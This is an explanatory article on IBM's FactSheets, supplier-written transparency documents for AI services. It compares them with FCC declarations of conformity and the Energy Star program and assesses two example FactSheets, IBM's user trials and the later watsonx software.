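# IBM FactSheets: suppliers' declarations of conformity for AI services

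## What a supplier's declaration is and why IBM proposed one for AI

A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an artificial intelligence (AI) service states what the service is for, how the supplier built and tested it, and where it fails. Researchers at IBM proposed the format in 2018 for business customers who buy AI over a network and cannot look inside it. They use "AI service" to mean a function that customers call through an API, the interface one program uses to send requests to another. For example, a customer might send a recording and get back a transcript, while the supplier keeps the models that produce the transcript and the data used to train them.

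*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) borrows its form from an older document, the supplier's declaration of conformity (SDoC). In an SDoC, a supplier states in writing that a product meets specified requirements, based on tests it may run itself. Under third-party certification, an independent body must confirm this.

US rules for electronics use both supplier's declarations of conformity (SDoCs) and certification. Digital circuits give off radio noise, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets technical limits. For products without a transmitter, such as LED bulbs and computer peripherals, the FCC accepts an SDoC. The responsible company makes sure the product complies, then sells it without filing an application or listing it in an FCC database. Under eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, the company submits a sample or test data only if the FCC asks. A device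 that transmits on purpose generally needs certification. An accredited laboratory tests it, a certification body reviews the results and issues the approval, and the details go into a public database. A mobile phone goes through both procedures because it contains a transmitter as well as ordinary digital circuitry.

Whether a supplier must comply with a rule is separate from who tests the product, although Arnold and colleagues describe SDoCs as often voluntary and certification as mandatory. Under the electronics rules, a maker of LED bulbs must comply but is responsible for the testing. It then declares that its bulbs meet a published limit. AI services had no comparable limits in 2018, so a FactSheet was at first closer to a disclosure than to a declaration of conformity. The IBM team expected this to change, with later FactSheets citing standard test protocols instead of describing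 each test at length.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Seven IBM researchers posted the first version of the proposal online in August 2018. A month earlier, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had presented datasheets, which describe single datasets, at a workshop. In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google presented model cards, which describe single trained models, at a conference. The IBM team, by then thirteen authors, released a revised version in February 2019 with "FactSheets" in its title. The final version, *FactSheets* by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, appeared in the July/September 2019 issue of the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* with fourteen authors. Both later versions list model cards among the work they build on, but also state that model cards came after the first posting, so the IBM proposal did not begin as a response to them.

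The paper's example of how the documents fit together is a service that translates speech from one language into speech in another. The service uses one model to turn the audio into text, a second to translate the text, and a third to turn the translation into speech. It may also use a model that detects the speaker's tone.

| Document | What it describes | In the speech translator |
|---|---|---|
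| Datasheet | One dataset: its origin, contents, collection and suitable uses | One for each dataset, such as the recordings behind the speech recognizer |
| Model card | One trained model: its intended use and its measured performance under different conditions | One each for the recognizer, the translator and the synthesizer |
| FactSheet | The whole service: purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage | One, covering everything from speech in to speech out |

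Lineage here means the record of which data, model versions, settings and tests were used for the service at a given time. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet. Suppliers may add test results to an existing FactSheet but never remove them.

Arnold and colleagues give three reasons for documenting the service as well as its parts. First, developers build their applications on the service, which hides the underlying models and datasets from them. Second, data scientists mostly make these services and software developers mostly use them, and a standard format, like a nutrition label, helps people communicate across that gap in expertise. Finally, a system can be unsafe even if its components are safe, and sometimes safe even if they are not.

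The expertise gap is the weakest of these reasons, because it supports standardizing any document, including model cards. The point about components is the strongest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the recognizer gets 95 in 100 sentences right and the translator gets 90 in 100 right. If their errors are independent, the two together get about 86 in 100 right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855), a figure that neither model card contains. Only a test of the whole service would give the true figure. It could well be lower, because the translator's card may report tests on clean written text, while inside the service it receives transcripts with misheard words and no punctuation. It could also be higher if the supplier has added a step that asks the speaker to repeat unclear sentences.

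A supplier often does not own every part of its service. If the company behind the speech translator buys its synthesizer from another firm, its FactSheet has to include facts that only the other firm has. Arnold and colleagues write that, ideally, each component supplier would produce its own FactSheet, and the company that assembles the service would attach these to its own and add whatever is missing. Some suppliers will want to keep details secret. The paper allows the seller of a fraud-detection service to withhold its exact algorithm if the seller names the general type of algorithm and supplies sample outputs with explanations.

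The IBM team argues that market pressure would make component suppliers cooperate, just as retailers pass their customers' demands on to manufacturers. This assumes that the buyer has bargaining power, but in much of today's market the supplier has more. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of them rely on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A small firm building on one of these has little power to demand paperwork from its supplier.

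Model cards are now routine for popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in January 2026. They found cards for 498 of them, though only 75.2% of the models had fields specifically about safety. Cards are less common across the roughly two million models on the site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% have a card, with a median length of about 238 words.

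Whole systems are much less thoroughly documented, and the gap that FactSheets were meant to fill remained at the end of 2025. Large AI developers publish system cards, which report on a system's capabilities and safety tests, but these mostly concern the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found an agent-specific system card for only 4 of the 30 agents. They found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. They add that behavior critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, which is close to the IBM team's argument about components.

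### The case for starting voluntarily

Arnold and colleagues proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, mainly because nobody yet knew what to require. Research groups used different measures of error and different methods of estimating it. There was no standard for testing how well a service performs when live data drift from the training data, and no satisfactory measure of whether a model is interpretable. Suppliers, customers and standards bodies would need time to agree on which questions to include. Arnold and colleagues also worried that compulsory outside checks, applied to immature requirements, could stifle a young industry.

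To explain why suppliers would disclose information voluntarily, the FactSheets paper draws on economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", which analyzes markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose that half the AI services on offer are careful work, worth $100 a month to a customer, and half are careless and worth $40. A customer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If a careful service costs $80 a month to run, its supplier leaves the market. Customers then realize that the remaining services are careless and pay no more than $40. A FactSheet is supposed to prevent this by letting careful suppliers show that their services are better and charge more for them.

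This works only if the careless supplier cannot write an equally good FactSheet. If suppliers can make false claims without penalty, the two documents look the same and the customer again pays a price based on average quality. So the lemons argument supports only disclosure that somebody can check.

In the journal version, Arnold and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They concede that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they may pick those that make the service look good. They want both codified precisely enough that a customer could repeat the test, which they think would make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary. But the main reason for making FactSheets voluntary at first was that such standards did not exist. Without standards, customers have little to check a FactSheet against, so FactSheets are least reliable during the voluntary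 period, when they most need to win trust.

Arnold and colleagues also concede that third-party certification may eventually come, though probably only for the highest-stakes uses, regulated business processes and the public sector. They compare these cases to children's toys, for which US law does not accept the manufacturer's own tests. They also cite the objection that self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation, but do not answer it.

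The proposal relied on pressure from buyers and peers to spread FactSheets. Suppliers with FactSheets would win customers, others would follow so as not to stand out, and the document would become a requirement in practice. For the peer effect, the paper cites a field experiment on openness in local governments, a very different setting from the software industry. The evidence now available from AI itself is mixed. Nearly all popular models have model cards, which looks like a norm that spread without a law. But Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between how often a model is downloaded and how fully its card covers governance matters (R² below 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is an imperfect test because users of free models are not paying customers, but these users do not seem to be rewarding disclosure.

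Peer pressure may also lead companies to be only moderately transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on what they make public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies have an incentive to avoid a low score but little reason to aim for a high one. The average score for all the companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

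### Energy Star as a test

Arnold and colleagues use Energy Star, the US government's mark for energy-efficient products, as their precedent for a voluntary label becoming a practical requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later ran it together with the Department of Energy. It is a strong example of voluntary uptake, since more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 product models by 2009. For most product types, manufacturers relied on their own test data, much as the IBM team wanted AI suppliers to do.

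Between June 2009 and March 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested whether it could cheat the Energy Star program. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. The program approved 15, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

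Approval of a computer monitor took 30 minutes. A "room air cleaner" passed even though the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The best-known product to pass was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The online system checked little besides its energy figures, which were plausible, and EPA officials agreed that probably no one had read the description. Officials did question the efficiency of a dehumidifier, but approved it once the fake company confirmed the number by e-mail. Real businesses wrote to two of the fake companies asking to buy their products.

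Only 4 of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after checking with the outside body, and a light bulb because it lacked results from a designated laboratory. These were the only two rejections among the 20 products. The one known failure of a third-party check was an air cleaner that was supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard. Officials took the applicant's word for this without asking the laboratory. They never responded to the application for the fourth product, a string of lights.

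GAO's test doesn't show how often real manufacturers lied, because its investigators lied on purpose. It also covered only how products got the label, not the checks on products already in stores. Those checks did catch some real cases. Complaints from competitors led to a dispute over how LG tested its refrigerators, and the Department of Energy ordered the company to take the label off some of them. The IBM team had this kind of peer pressure in mind, but here it worked only after customers had bought the refrigerators.

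By April 10, 2010, the agencies had stopped approving products through self-certification and automated review, according to BuildingGreen, a trade publication. GAO reported in a follow-up that new third-party certification procedures took effect on January 1, 2011. Under the rule described in EPA's *Third-Party Certification*, a product can carry the label only after an EPA-recognized laboratory tests it and a recognized certification body reviews it. Manufacturers could still test in-house if staff from a certification body watched, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains. The covert test was one of several causes of the change. EPA had published a plan for independent testing in December 2009, before GAO reported, and EPA's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* also lists critical inspector general reports and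 the growing value of rebates tied to the label.

When the IBM team cited Energy Star in 2019, the program was still voluntary but had already required outside certification for eight years. That makes it a good precedent for a label that spreads without compulsion, but not for leaving the testing to suppliers. FactSheets have one advantage over Energy Star, because a customer can check a speech translator's accuracy by sending it test recordings and counting the errors, which is far easier than measuring a refrigerator's power use in a laboratory. But the customer has no such way to check what data the supplier used or how often it retrained the models.

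Third-party testing can also fail. In June 2026, a test laboratory in Dongguan, China, admitted that it had submitted reports with data copied from other reports, often for different products. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) lists 33 identifiers for products that had apparently relied on the laboratory's copied reports in certification, the stricter of the two procedures.

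The FCC has since lost confidence in its SDoC procedure too. In 1996 it decided against making suppliers file anything, reasoning that filing adds no assurance as long as competent laboratories follow the proper methods. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted in July, the commission wrote that the assumptions behind the procedure "no longer hold". It is mostly concerned about equipment from hostile states, which has little bearing on a speech translator. Its proposed remedy is more relevant. Suppliers would still declare conformity themselves, but would have to register every device under a unique number on a public list. Arnold and colleagues imagined something similar for AI, with suppliers' systems automatically posting FactSheets to a ledger that nobody can alter. The ledger would keep a supplier from quietly replacing an old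 FactSheet, but wouldn't prevent it from posting false figures.

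## Two completed FactSheets: a fingerprint service and an object detector

How much a customer can learn from a truthful FactSheet depends on its questions. Arnold and colleagues attached a questionnaire to the February 2019 version of their paper. It has about 40 main questions in five categories, and most of the questions have follow-ups.

| Category | What the supplier describes | Questions from the list |
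|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The service, its target users and how they use it | "What is the intended use of the service output?" |
| Basic performance | Test data, methods and results, including any outside tests | "Which datasets was the service tested on?" |
| Safety | Possible harm to people, fairness, explanations, and performance when the data change | "Is there any mechanism for redress if individuals are negatively affected?" |
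| Security | Attacks, misuse and the protection of users' data | "How could this service be attacked or abused?" |
| Lineage | The training data, and how and when the supplier trained the models | "Which datasets was the service trained on?" and "When were the models last updated?" |

A supplier may skip a question that does not apply to its service. It may also answer "Proprietary", meaning that it cannot disclose the information publicly, usually for competitive reasons. This option is a poor fit for the lineage questions, because Arnold and colleagues want users, regulators and the people a service affects to be able to audit it, which requires lineage information. A supplier could give an auditor these details privately, but the questionnaire does not require it to.

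FactSheets are also supposed to be permanent, with old results and versions kept unchanged. The IBM team expects software to record most of the answers while the supplier builds the service, because filling in the form by hand is laborious.

One of the paper's two invented examples, a service that tracks trending topics on social media, shows how FactSheet versions might work. Its supplier issues a new FactSheet with every update, typically every six months, and lists the sections that have changed. A customer would find it difficult to tell whether the service had improved by comparing versions, because the only test result in the FactSheet itself is a maximum response time of two seconds. The supplier publishes its accuracy results separately, in yearly reports.

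The ban on deleting results also has a gap, because it covers only results that the supplier has already published. A supplier could run ten tests and publish only the best result without breaking the ban.

### The fictitious fingerprint service

The paper's other example is a fingerprint service from an invented company, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services. A lock manufacturer builds the service into doors that it sells to call centers. An employee types an identification number and puts a finger on a sensor, and the lock sends the number and the fingerprint to the service. If the print matches the one on file for that number, the door opens without anyone reviewing the decision.

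A system like this typically gives each pair of prints a similarity score and accepts scores above a threshold. *Benchmark area*, a page from BioLab, the University of Bologna laboratory that runs fingerprint benchmarks, defines two error rates. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts that the system refuses, and the false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also refuses more genuine users, so developers usually report refusals at several thresholds.

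The invented company tested its service on FVC2002 DB1, a public set of prints from a 2002 competition. Its results work out like this for 1,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 impostor attempts:

| Measure | Impostors accepted | Genuine attempts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate (EER), where the two rates are the same | 37 | 37 |
| FMR100, with at most 1% of impostors accepted | 10 | 60 |
| FMR1000, with at most 0.1% accepted | 1 | Not reported |
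| ZeroFMR, with none accepted | 0 | 124 |

Suppose employees at a call center use its fingerprint locks 1,000 times a day. If the locks are set to let in one impostor in 100, they will reject about 60 genuine attempts a day. At the setting that kept out every impostor in the test, they will reject about 124. Many of the rejected employees will get in on a second try, but someone with worn fingertips may fail repeatedly.

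The company lists FMR1000 among its metrics but omits it from the results. The missing figure must lie between 60 and 124, because refusals cannot fall as the threshold rises. That is a wide range for a setting that a lock manufacturer might well want. More importantly, the company does not state which threshold it uses. It must have chosen one, because the service returns only a yes or a no, but customers cannot tell from the FactSheet which row of the table applies to their doors.

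Customers also can't tell whether these figures are any good. *AFID* (2026), a paper on a new fingerprint-matching system, reports results for five matchers on the main part of the same test set. At the 0.1% setting that the company left out, they refuse between 1 and 8 of every 1,000 genuine attempts. The four with published equal error rates range from 0.08% to 0.39%, compared with the company's 3.7%. The comparison is harsh because the company dates its algorithm to 2010, but anyone buying locks today would want to make it.

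The company warns that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labor, and it admits that people without fingerprints can't use it at all. The service has no mechanism for redress, and no third party has tested it. The company also says that customers should use the service only for access control and never to investigate crimes, but that it has no procedures to prevent such misuse. These answers are useful because a customer such as a lock manufacturer that sells to construction sites would know to choose another service.

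But the company didn't follow up its own warning when it checked for fairness. It tried the service on its employees and other office workers in the building, including men and women, younger and older adults, and people with a range of skin tones, and noticed no systematic differences. Few of these people are likely to have done the manual work that the company already knows to be a problem. The company doesn't say how many people it tested or give error rates for any group, so a customer couldn't judge even the result for office workers.

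The answers about data have similar gaps. The company trained its models on public databases including FVC2000, FVC2002 and FVC2004, and also took its test prints from FVC2002. It says it tested on a held-out set, as the competition specified, but does not say which FVC2002 prints it used for training. If any test prints were also used for training, the true error rates are probably higher than the published ones. On consent, the company names the databases it downloaded and admits it made no further checks. It does not mention the consent of the call center employees, whose fingerprints the service handles every day.

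The company answers only "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance, how it trained the models and when it last updated them. Withholding the update date protects very little, because the company already gives April 12, 2010 as the date of the current algorithm in the purpose section. The secrecy about monitoring matters more. An employee visits customers once a quarter and tries the service on a few people, but the company keeps the trend in the results confidential, so customers don't learn from these checks whether the service is getting worse.

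Arnold and colleagues write that they expect a real supplier to answer in much more detail, so it would be unfair to treat this example as their ideal. But the paper's rules allow every weak answer described here, except perhaps the missing FMR1000, which looks like an oversight.

### IBM's Object Detector

IBM later wrote FactSheets for real models, and one from 2020 is much more thorough about testing. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) reproduces it in full. The FactSheet covers the Object Detector, a model IBM offered in an open-source catalog, the Model Asset eXchange. The model finds objects in a photograph, draws a box around each one and labels it with one of 80 classes, such as person, bicycle or car.

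The intended readers were developers choosing a model from the catalog, and the team designed a template of only ten questions for them. The questions cover the training and test data, accuracy, bias, robustness and the conditions in which the model does well or badly. Unlike the 2019 questionnaire, the template has no question about outside testing, redress or how often the supplier retrains the model.

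The detector scored 21 out of 100 on mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for this task. A detection counts as correct only if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one closely enough. For each class, testers measure the share of detections that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects, and average these shares. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all the classes. False alarms and badly placed boxes also lower the score, so 21 is not the percentage of objects the model finds.

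The model processed a 600-by-600-pixel image in 30 milliseconds, or about 33 images a second. IBM's team warned that speed depends heavily on the hardware and advised readers to use the figure mainly for comparing models.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report scores between 40.9 and 57.5 for their company's models on COCO, the public collection of labeled photographs that IBM's detector also used. Those models need between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image, though on a different graphics card. A developer who found IBM's FactSheet today would need newer figures to see how far behind the model is.

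The most informative part of the FactSheet is a test of how imperfect images affect the detector's output. The team added various kinds of noise and blur to 100 photographs, at five levels of severity, and compared the output before and after. They checked whether the number of detections and the set of labels changed, and measured how far the boxes moved.

In one example, the detector labels the objects in the original photograph as a person and a teddy bear, and those in the altered photograph as a person and a dog. Set stability is the number of labels the two sets share divided by the number of different labels across both sets. Here the sets share one label (person) out of three (person, teddy bear and dog), so set stability is 1/3, or about 0.33.

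The detector does far better on the other two measures for the same pair of images. It made two detections in each image, for a perfect detection stability score of 1, and the boxes hardly moved, for a score of 0.94. A supplier that published only these two numbers could make the detector look almost unaffected by noise, even though the noise changed a label from teddy bear to dog. This is a good argument for the IBM team's view that suppliers should not choose their own metrics.

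Across the 100 photographs, the mildest level of several kinds of noise and blur cut stability to about 50%. The FactSheet describes the detector's performance on noisy data as quite poor. With so few photographs, the 50% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Stability also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so the detector counts as stable if it mistakes a cat for a dog in both the clean and the noisy photograph.

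The team also tested images that they had altered on purpose to fool the detector, and found it "not very robust".

The Object Detector's FactSheet cites research on gender bias in photo-captioning programs trained on the same collection. That research gives reason to suspect a problem in the Object Detector, but it did not test it. IBM's team tells readers that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds of bias and advises them to run their own tests.

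The entry on domain shift, meaning a change from the kind of data used in training to a different kind, reads only "No domain shift evaluation occurred." The training and test photographs both came from COCO, so the score of 21 applies to pictures like those in COCO, and results could well be worse on others. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) found in *RF-DETR* that recent detectors were so closely fitted to COCO that they lost performance on real-world images.

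The FactSheet lists poor conditions, such as bad lighting and objects partly outside the frame, but these are general warnings without measurements. One is that a model trained on cars may miss a truck or label it a car. This example is odd because COCO's 80 classes include trucks.

Richards and colleagues imagine a developer using the detector in a service that sorts photographs of damaged public property, which residents send from their phones. They write that the FactSheet lets this developer decide whether to use the model or keep looking, and assess whether its performance will drift over time. The first claim is reasonable, since a developer who expects blurry pictures taken in poor light has good grounds to keep looking. The second goes too far. The team never tested the detector on a different kind of data, so the developer learns only that drift is an open question.

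### Disclosing facts and meeting a standard

The Object Detector's FactSheet is the more candid of the two. It reports the unflattering results, explains how they were obtained and lists the tests that were not run. However, IBM had less to lose by disclosing this than the fictitious fingerprint company, because it was giving the model away. A company whose income depends on a single product has a stronger reason to answer "Proprietary".

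The FactSheet openly describes a detector that handles noise badly and resists attacks poorly. The format doesn't penalize these weaknesses, because neither the 2019 questionnaire nor the 2020 template has a pass mark. A supplier completes a FactSheet by answering the questions, however bad the answers are, so it is a disclosure and not yet a declaration of conformity.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show what a requirement would add for fingerprint systems. In biometric checks, the false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, and the false non-match rate should be below 5%. Suppliers must test under a named international standard, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative.

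The fictitious service would miss the 5% mark. It already refuses 6.0% of genuine attempts while accepting 1 impostor in 100, and tightening the threshold to accept only 1 in 10,000 could only increase the refusals. It also has no alternative for people without fingerprints. NIST wrote these rules for online accounts, so they would not bind a company that makes door locks, but a reader can use them to judge the company's figures, which isn't possible from the FactSheet alone.

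Arnold and colleagues expected later FactSheets to cite standard test protocols, which would solve some of the problems in the two examples. The fingerprint company could not have dropped FMR1000 if a protocol required it, and IBM would have had to test for domain shift. But a protocol specifies only how to measure a system. Somebody still has to decide what result is good enough, which is why NIST has both a test standard and numerical limits.

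There are good reasons not to write the same limit into every FactSheet. A detector too unreliable for directing repair crews may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, and the IBM team points out that no threshold for a fairness measure applies in every context. They suggest that a FactSheet could instead form the basis of a service level agreement, a contract in which the supplier promises a certain quality of service. A lock manufacturer could then set its own limit, say at most 50 refusals in 1,000 genuine attempts with no more than 1 impostor in 10,000 accepted, and could tell from the published figures that the fictitious service would fail. But it would need to know which error rates matter for a door and what values are achievable, and Arnold and colleagues write that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services.

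## IBM's trials with developers and a healthcare team, and the software that followed

In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, IBM researchers Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) tried FactSheets on developers who were new to the format, whereas the fingerprint and Object Detector FactSheets had come from people who already believed in it. Most of the researchers had worked on the original proposal. They first interviewed six data scientists about how they document their work. They then recruited nine IBM developers, showed each a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, and asked them to write a similar one for their own model. The finished documents were meant for a marketplace where users could search for and compare models. Six of the nine developers later answered only ten questions, in individual one-hour sessions with a researcher.

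All nine developers liked the idea, as did five of the six interviewees. Writing the FactSheets was harder, partly because people had forgotten what they had done. For one FactSheet, the team needed to know how a data scientist had transformed a small table of 1,000 rows from 25 columns to 12. The answer was in an old code file, and finding it took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist still worked there and could help.

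Most of the developers also assumed that bias would not be a problem for their model. They wrote that the question did not apply, even when the researchers' follow-up questions revealed ways it might. A reader who sees only "not applicable" cannot tell whether the developer considered the question. Hind and colleagues add that developers who know about bias may just state that the training data contain no protected characteristics, such as race. That is a weak defense, because a lending model without race data can still treat racial groups differently if it uses postal codes.

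The developers also didn't know who would read their FactSheets, so they couldn't judge what to include. The researchers found two exceptions. One was a human resources team whose salary and retention models go to a known group of reviewers every year. The other was financial services, where dedicated teams write documents of around 100 pages for regulators with known criteria.

Developers appreciated the shorter form, which had ten questions instead of 39, but still found it difficult and time-consuming to fill in. Those who knew their model well tended to leave out information that a newcomer would need. Even a short question such as "What are the model's performance metrics?" requires the developer to run tests, remember the results and guess how much the reader understands.

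### One template for each kind of reader

IBM's response in 2020 was to stop looking for a single form. Richards and colleagues, who by then had helped to write FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, set out a method with seven steps:

1. A FactSheet team asks likely readers what decisions they make and how much they know about AI.
2. The team asks the producers what facts they could supply.
3. It turns the answers into a FactSheet template.
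4. It fills in the template itself, to find questions that don't work.
5. The real producers fill it in.
6. Readers go through the result item by item and point out what is missing, confusing or unnecessary.
7. The team repeats the process for other audiences.

The method can be quick. Richards and colleagues suggest starting with one person in each role and talking to each for half an hour.

They illustrate the need for several templates with the Object Detector. A developer browsing IBM's model catalog wants to know whether the model suits a project and how to connect it to other software. If the developer then uses it in the service for sorting photographs of property damage, a city ethics board might have to approve that service. The board would need different questions:

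| Topic | Developer browsing the catalog | City ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Information about the model, with links to technical papers | Only the classes of model used in the service |
| Data | Information about the training and test data | Details of both, including how the data are distributed |
| Bias | One of four performance metrics | All possible issues, even if the training data contain no protected attributes |
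| Weak points | Circumstances in which the model performs poorly | Kinds of input that the service will handle poorly |
| Privacy | No separate question | Data handling and compliance with EU privacy law, both in detail |

The board's question about bias can't be met with the easy answer that worried the researchers in 2019, and it suits the example. Richards and colleagues imagine that crowded streets make damage harder for the model to detect, so the city sends more repair crews to wealthier, less crowded neighborhoods. No protected attribute is involved, and a developer looking only at the catalog would have little reason to think of this problem. But asking a better question doesn't produce a test result, and IBM would have had to tell the board that the answer was unknown.

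The catalog template is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because its ten questions match the 2019 short form almost word for word, in a slightly different order. The ethics board is imaginary, so the example shows what a second template might contain, but not that a real board would find it useful.

Tailoring also makes FactSheets harder to compare. In 2019, three of the six interviewees said they would use FactSheets to compare models, and many of the developers wanted to do the same. Richards and colleagues accept that their method will not lead organizations to a common template. Suppose one supplier's template covers accuracy on clear photographs and another's covers accuracy on photographs from phones. Both suppliers could truthfully report 90%, and a buyer still couldn't tell which detector is better. This undermines the market argument for voluntary FactSheets.

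FactSheets that share a template can still differ in quality. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020), Piorkowski, González and colleagues asked 35 model builders to rate excerpts from six FactSheets that IBM had published, all with the same sections. The raters seemed to prefer the FactSheets for the Object Detector and an audio classifier, although most sections had only a handful of ratings.

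### The healthcare trial

The fullest test of the method took place over three months at a healthcare AI organization. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed its staff as they wrote FactSheets for four models. They held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with the people making the FactSheets and ten with readers.

| Model | State of the FactSheet | Readers interviewed |
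|---|---|---|
| Finds relevant insurance policy text for investigators of Medicaid fraud and waste | Finished | 7 |
| Predicts the relative risk of death during a hospital stay | Finished | 3 |
| Identifies risks of complications from surgery | Draft | None |
| Identifies groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did | Draft | None |

The staff did not need design training to follow the method. One data scientist tried to save time by skipping the conversations with readers and filling in a FactSheet based on an example from IBM's website. Much of it did not suit the readers, and the team had to rewrite it. After that, the other teams talked to readers first. Most of the people making FactSheets said the method had exposed gaps in what they documented. The template for the Medicaid model gained questions about matters such as regulatory requirements and when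 to stop using the model.

Each person on these teams spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet. The two people on the Medicaid model spent a total of 39 hours, and the three on the hospital model spent 33. Piorkowski and colleagues write that other teams can reuse a template with very little extra work, and the hospital team started from the Medicaid template. If reuse was that easy, creating the template can't have taken most of the time, because the second FactSheet took nearly as long as the first. Staff said they spent their time arranging meetings with readers and searching scattered documents for facts. The totals don't include the readers' time.

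Nine of the ten readers thought the FactSheet was better than their previous documentation. The tenth already knew the hospital model's existing documents well and saw no benefit in a new one. Readers mostly liked having everything in one place. Several expected to need fewer meetings, and one described the old routine of asking a colleague, who would ask another, who would send "some old weird spreadsheet".

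The readers were less sure what the numbers meant. A business analyst reading the Medicaid FactSheet asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" A colleague who deals with customers wanted the same guidance, and a regulatory specialist asked how to interpret the metrics. The specialist also wanted to see the known risks and what the team had done about them. Leaving that information out is a serious omission in a document for a regulatory specialist. Readers still gave the FactSheets high marks for completeness and clarity, apparently even when they couldn't use some of the main results, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether the FactSheets would improve anyone's decisions.

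The trial did not measure decisions, and it had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the FactSheet method from the effect of gathering scattered records into one document. Any sensible document that took staff 35 hours to compile might have pleased readers just as much. A better test would give some readers the FactSheet and others the old documents, ask both groups whether the model suits a particular hospital, and count the correct answers. All three authors worked at IBM and had helped to design the method, and their May 2022 summary describes Hind as the leader of IBM's FactSheets project. They were open about the missing information, but had an obvious interest in a favorable result.

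There is also no sign that anyone outside the organization read the FactSheets. The paper lists two readers as "Customer" in one place, but elsewhere it calls them "customer-facing" and describes all the participants as part of the AI organization. So no hospital, fraud investigator or patient had a say in whether the FactSheets were useful. Customers were more likely to see extracts. One consultant was pleased to find a paragraph she could copy into a document for a client, and three readers wanted more about how the Medicaid model differed from competing products. Sales documents based on a FactSheet can help customers, but the supplier decides which parts of it they see.

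### From research project to software

IBM was already turning FactSheets into a product by the time of the healthcare trial. Dobrin (2020) announced on December 9 that the company would add them to its data science software during 2021. Customers would define a template, and the software would collect facts as people built and ran their models, then produce reports for "internal and external transparency". By January 2022 the tool was available on IBM's cloud, and IBM (2022) said it could also collect facts about models on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms.

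The product, AI Factsheets, started as part of IBM's data catalog and later became a separate service. It is now a component of watsonx.governance, a larger package for managing a company's AI. IBM stopped supporting stand-alone use with version 5.3.0, according to its *AI Factsheets*.

Automatic capture is a direct answer to the forgetting that the researchers saw in 2019. Once someone turns on tracking for a model, the software adds facts to its factsheet (IBM's spelling for the product) whenever people save, test or deploy the model. The documentation from IBM lists many of these facts. Most are things that a computer already knows, and the questions that require judgment remain with people:

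| Topic | What the software can record | What people must decide or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The name and version of the project | What the model is for, how critical it is and when not to use it |
| Training | The source of the data and the type of model | Whether the data suit the purpose |
| Performance | The latest accuracy results, and the model's speed and workload | Which test data to use and what result is good enough |
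| Fairness | Differences in results between monitored groups | Which groups to monitor and how large a difference is acceptable |
| Approval | The model's stage, from development to operation | Whether the model should go ahead |

Automation could mislead most easily on fairness. The software can calculate whether a lending model approves fewer women than men, but only if somebody has set up that comparison, and a developer who believes that bias doesn't apply probably won't. Hind and colleagues had suggested a guided series of questions for topics that developers often dismiss, which would address this problem better than automatic capture does.

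OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) describes an IBM example that combines the two approaches, a FactSheet for a model that predicts mortgage approvals. IBM's team interviewed people about the model's purpose and required tests, while software recorded how the data scientist changed the data, what new variables they defined and which tests they ran. Such a record would have avoided the two-day search for the missing data transformations. A FactSheet for an audio classifier, prepared through interviews and repeated revisions, took about a week of work, close to the totals in the healthcare trial.

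The software drops the original rule against removing old results. Each category in a factsheet shows the most recent activity, and IBM warns that a new evaluation overwrites the previous one. If a model got 92% of cases right in testing and 84% once in use, the factsheet would show only the 84%, and readers would not see that performance had fallen. A company can export a report before each new evaluation, but it has to remember to do so. A data scientist in the healthcare trial had asked for a history of evaluations.

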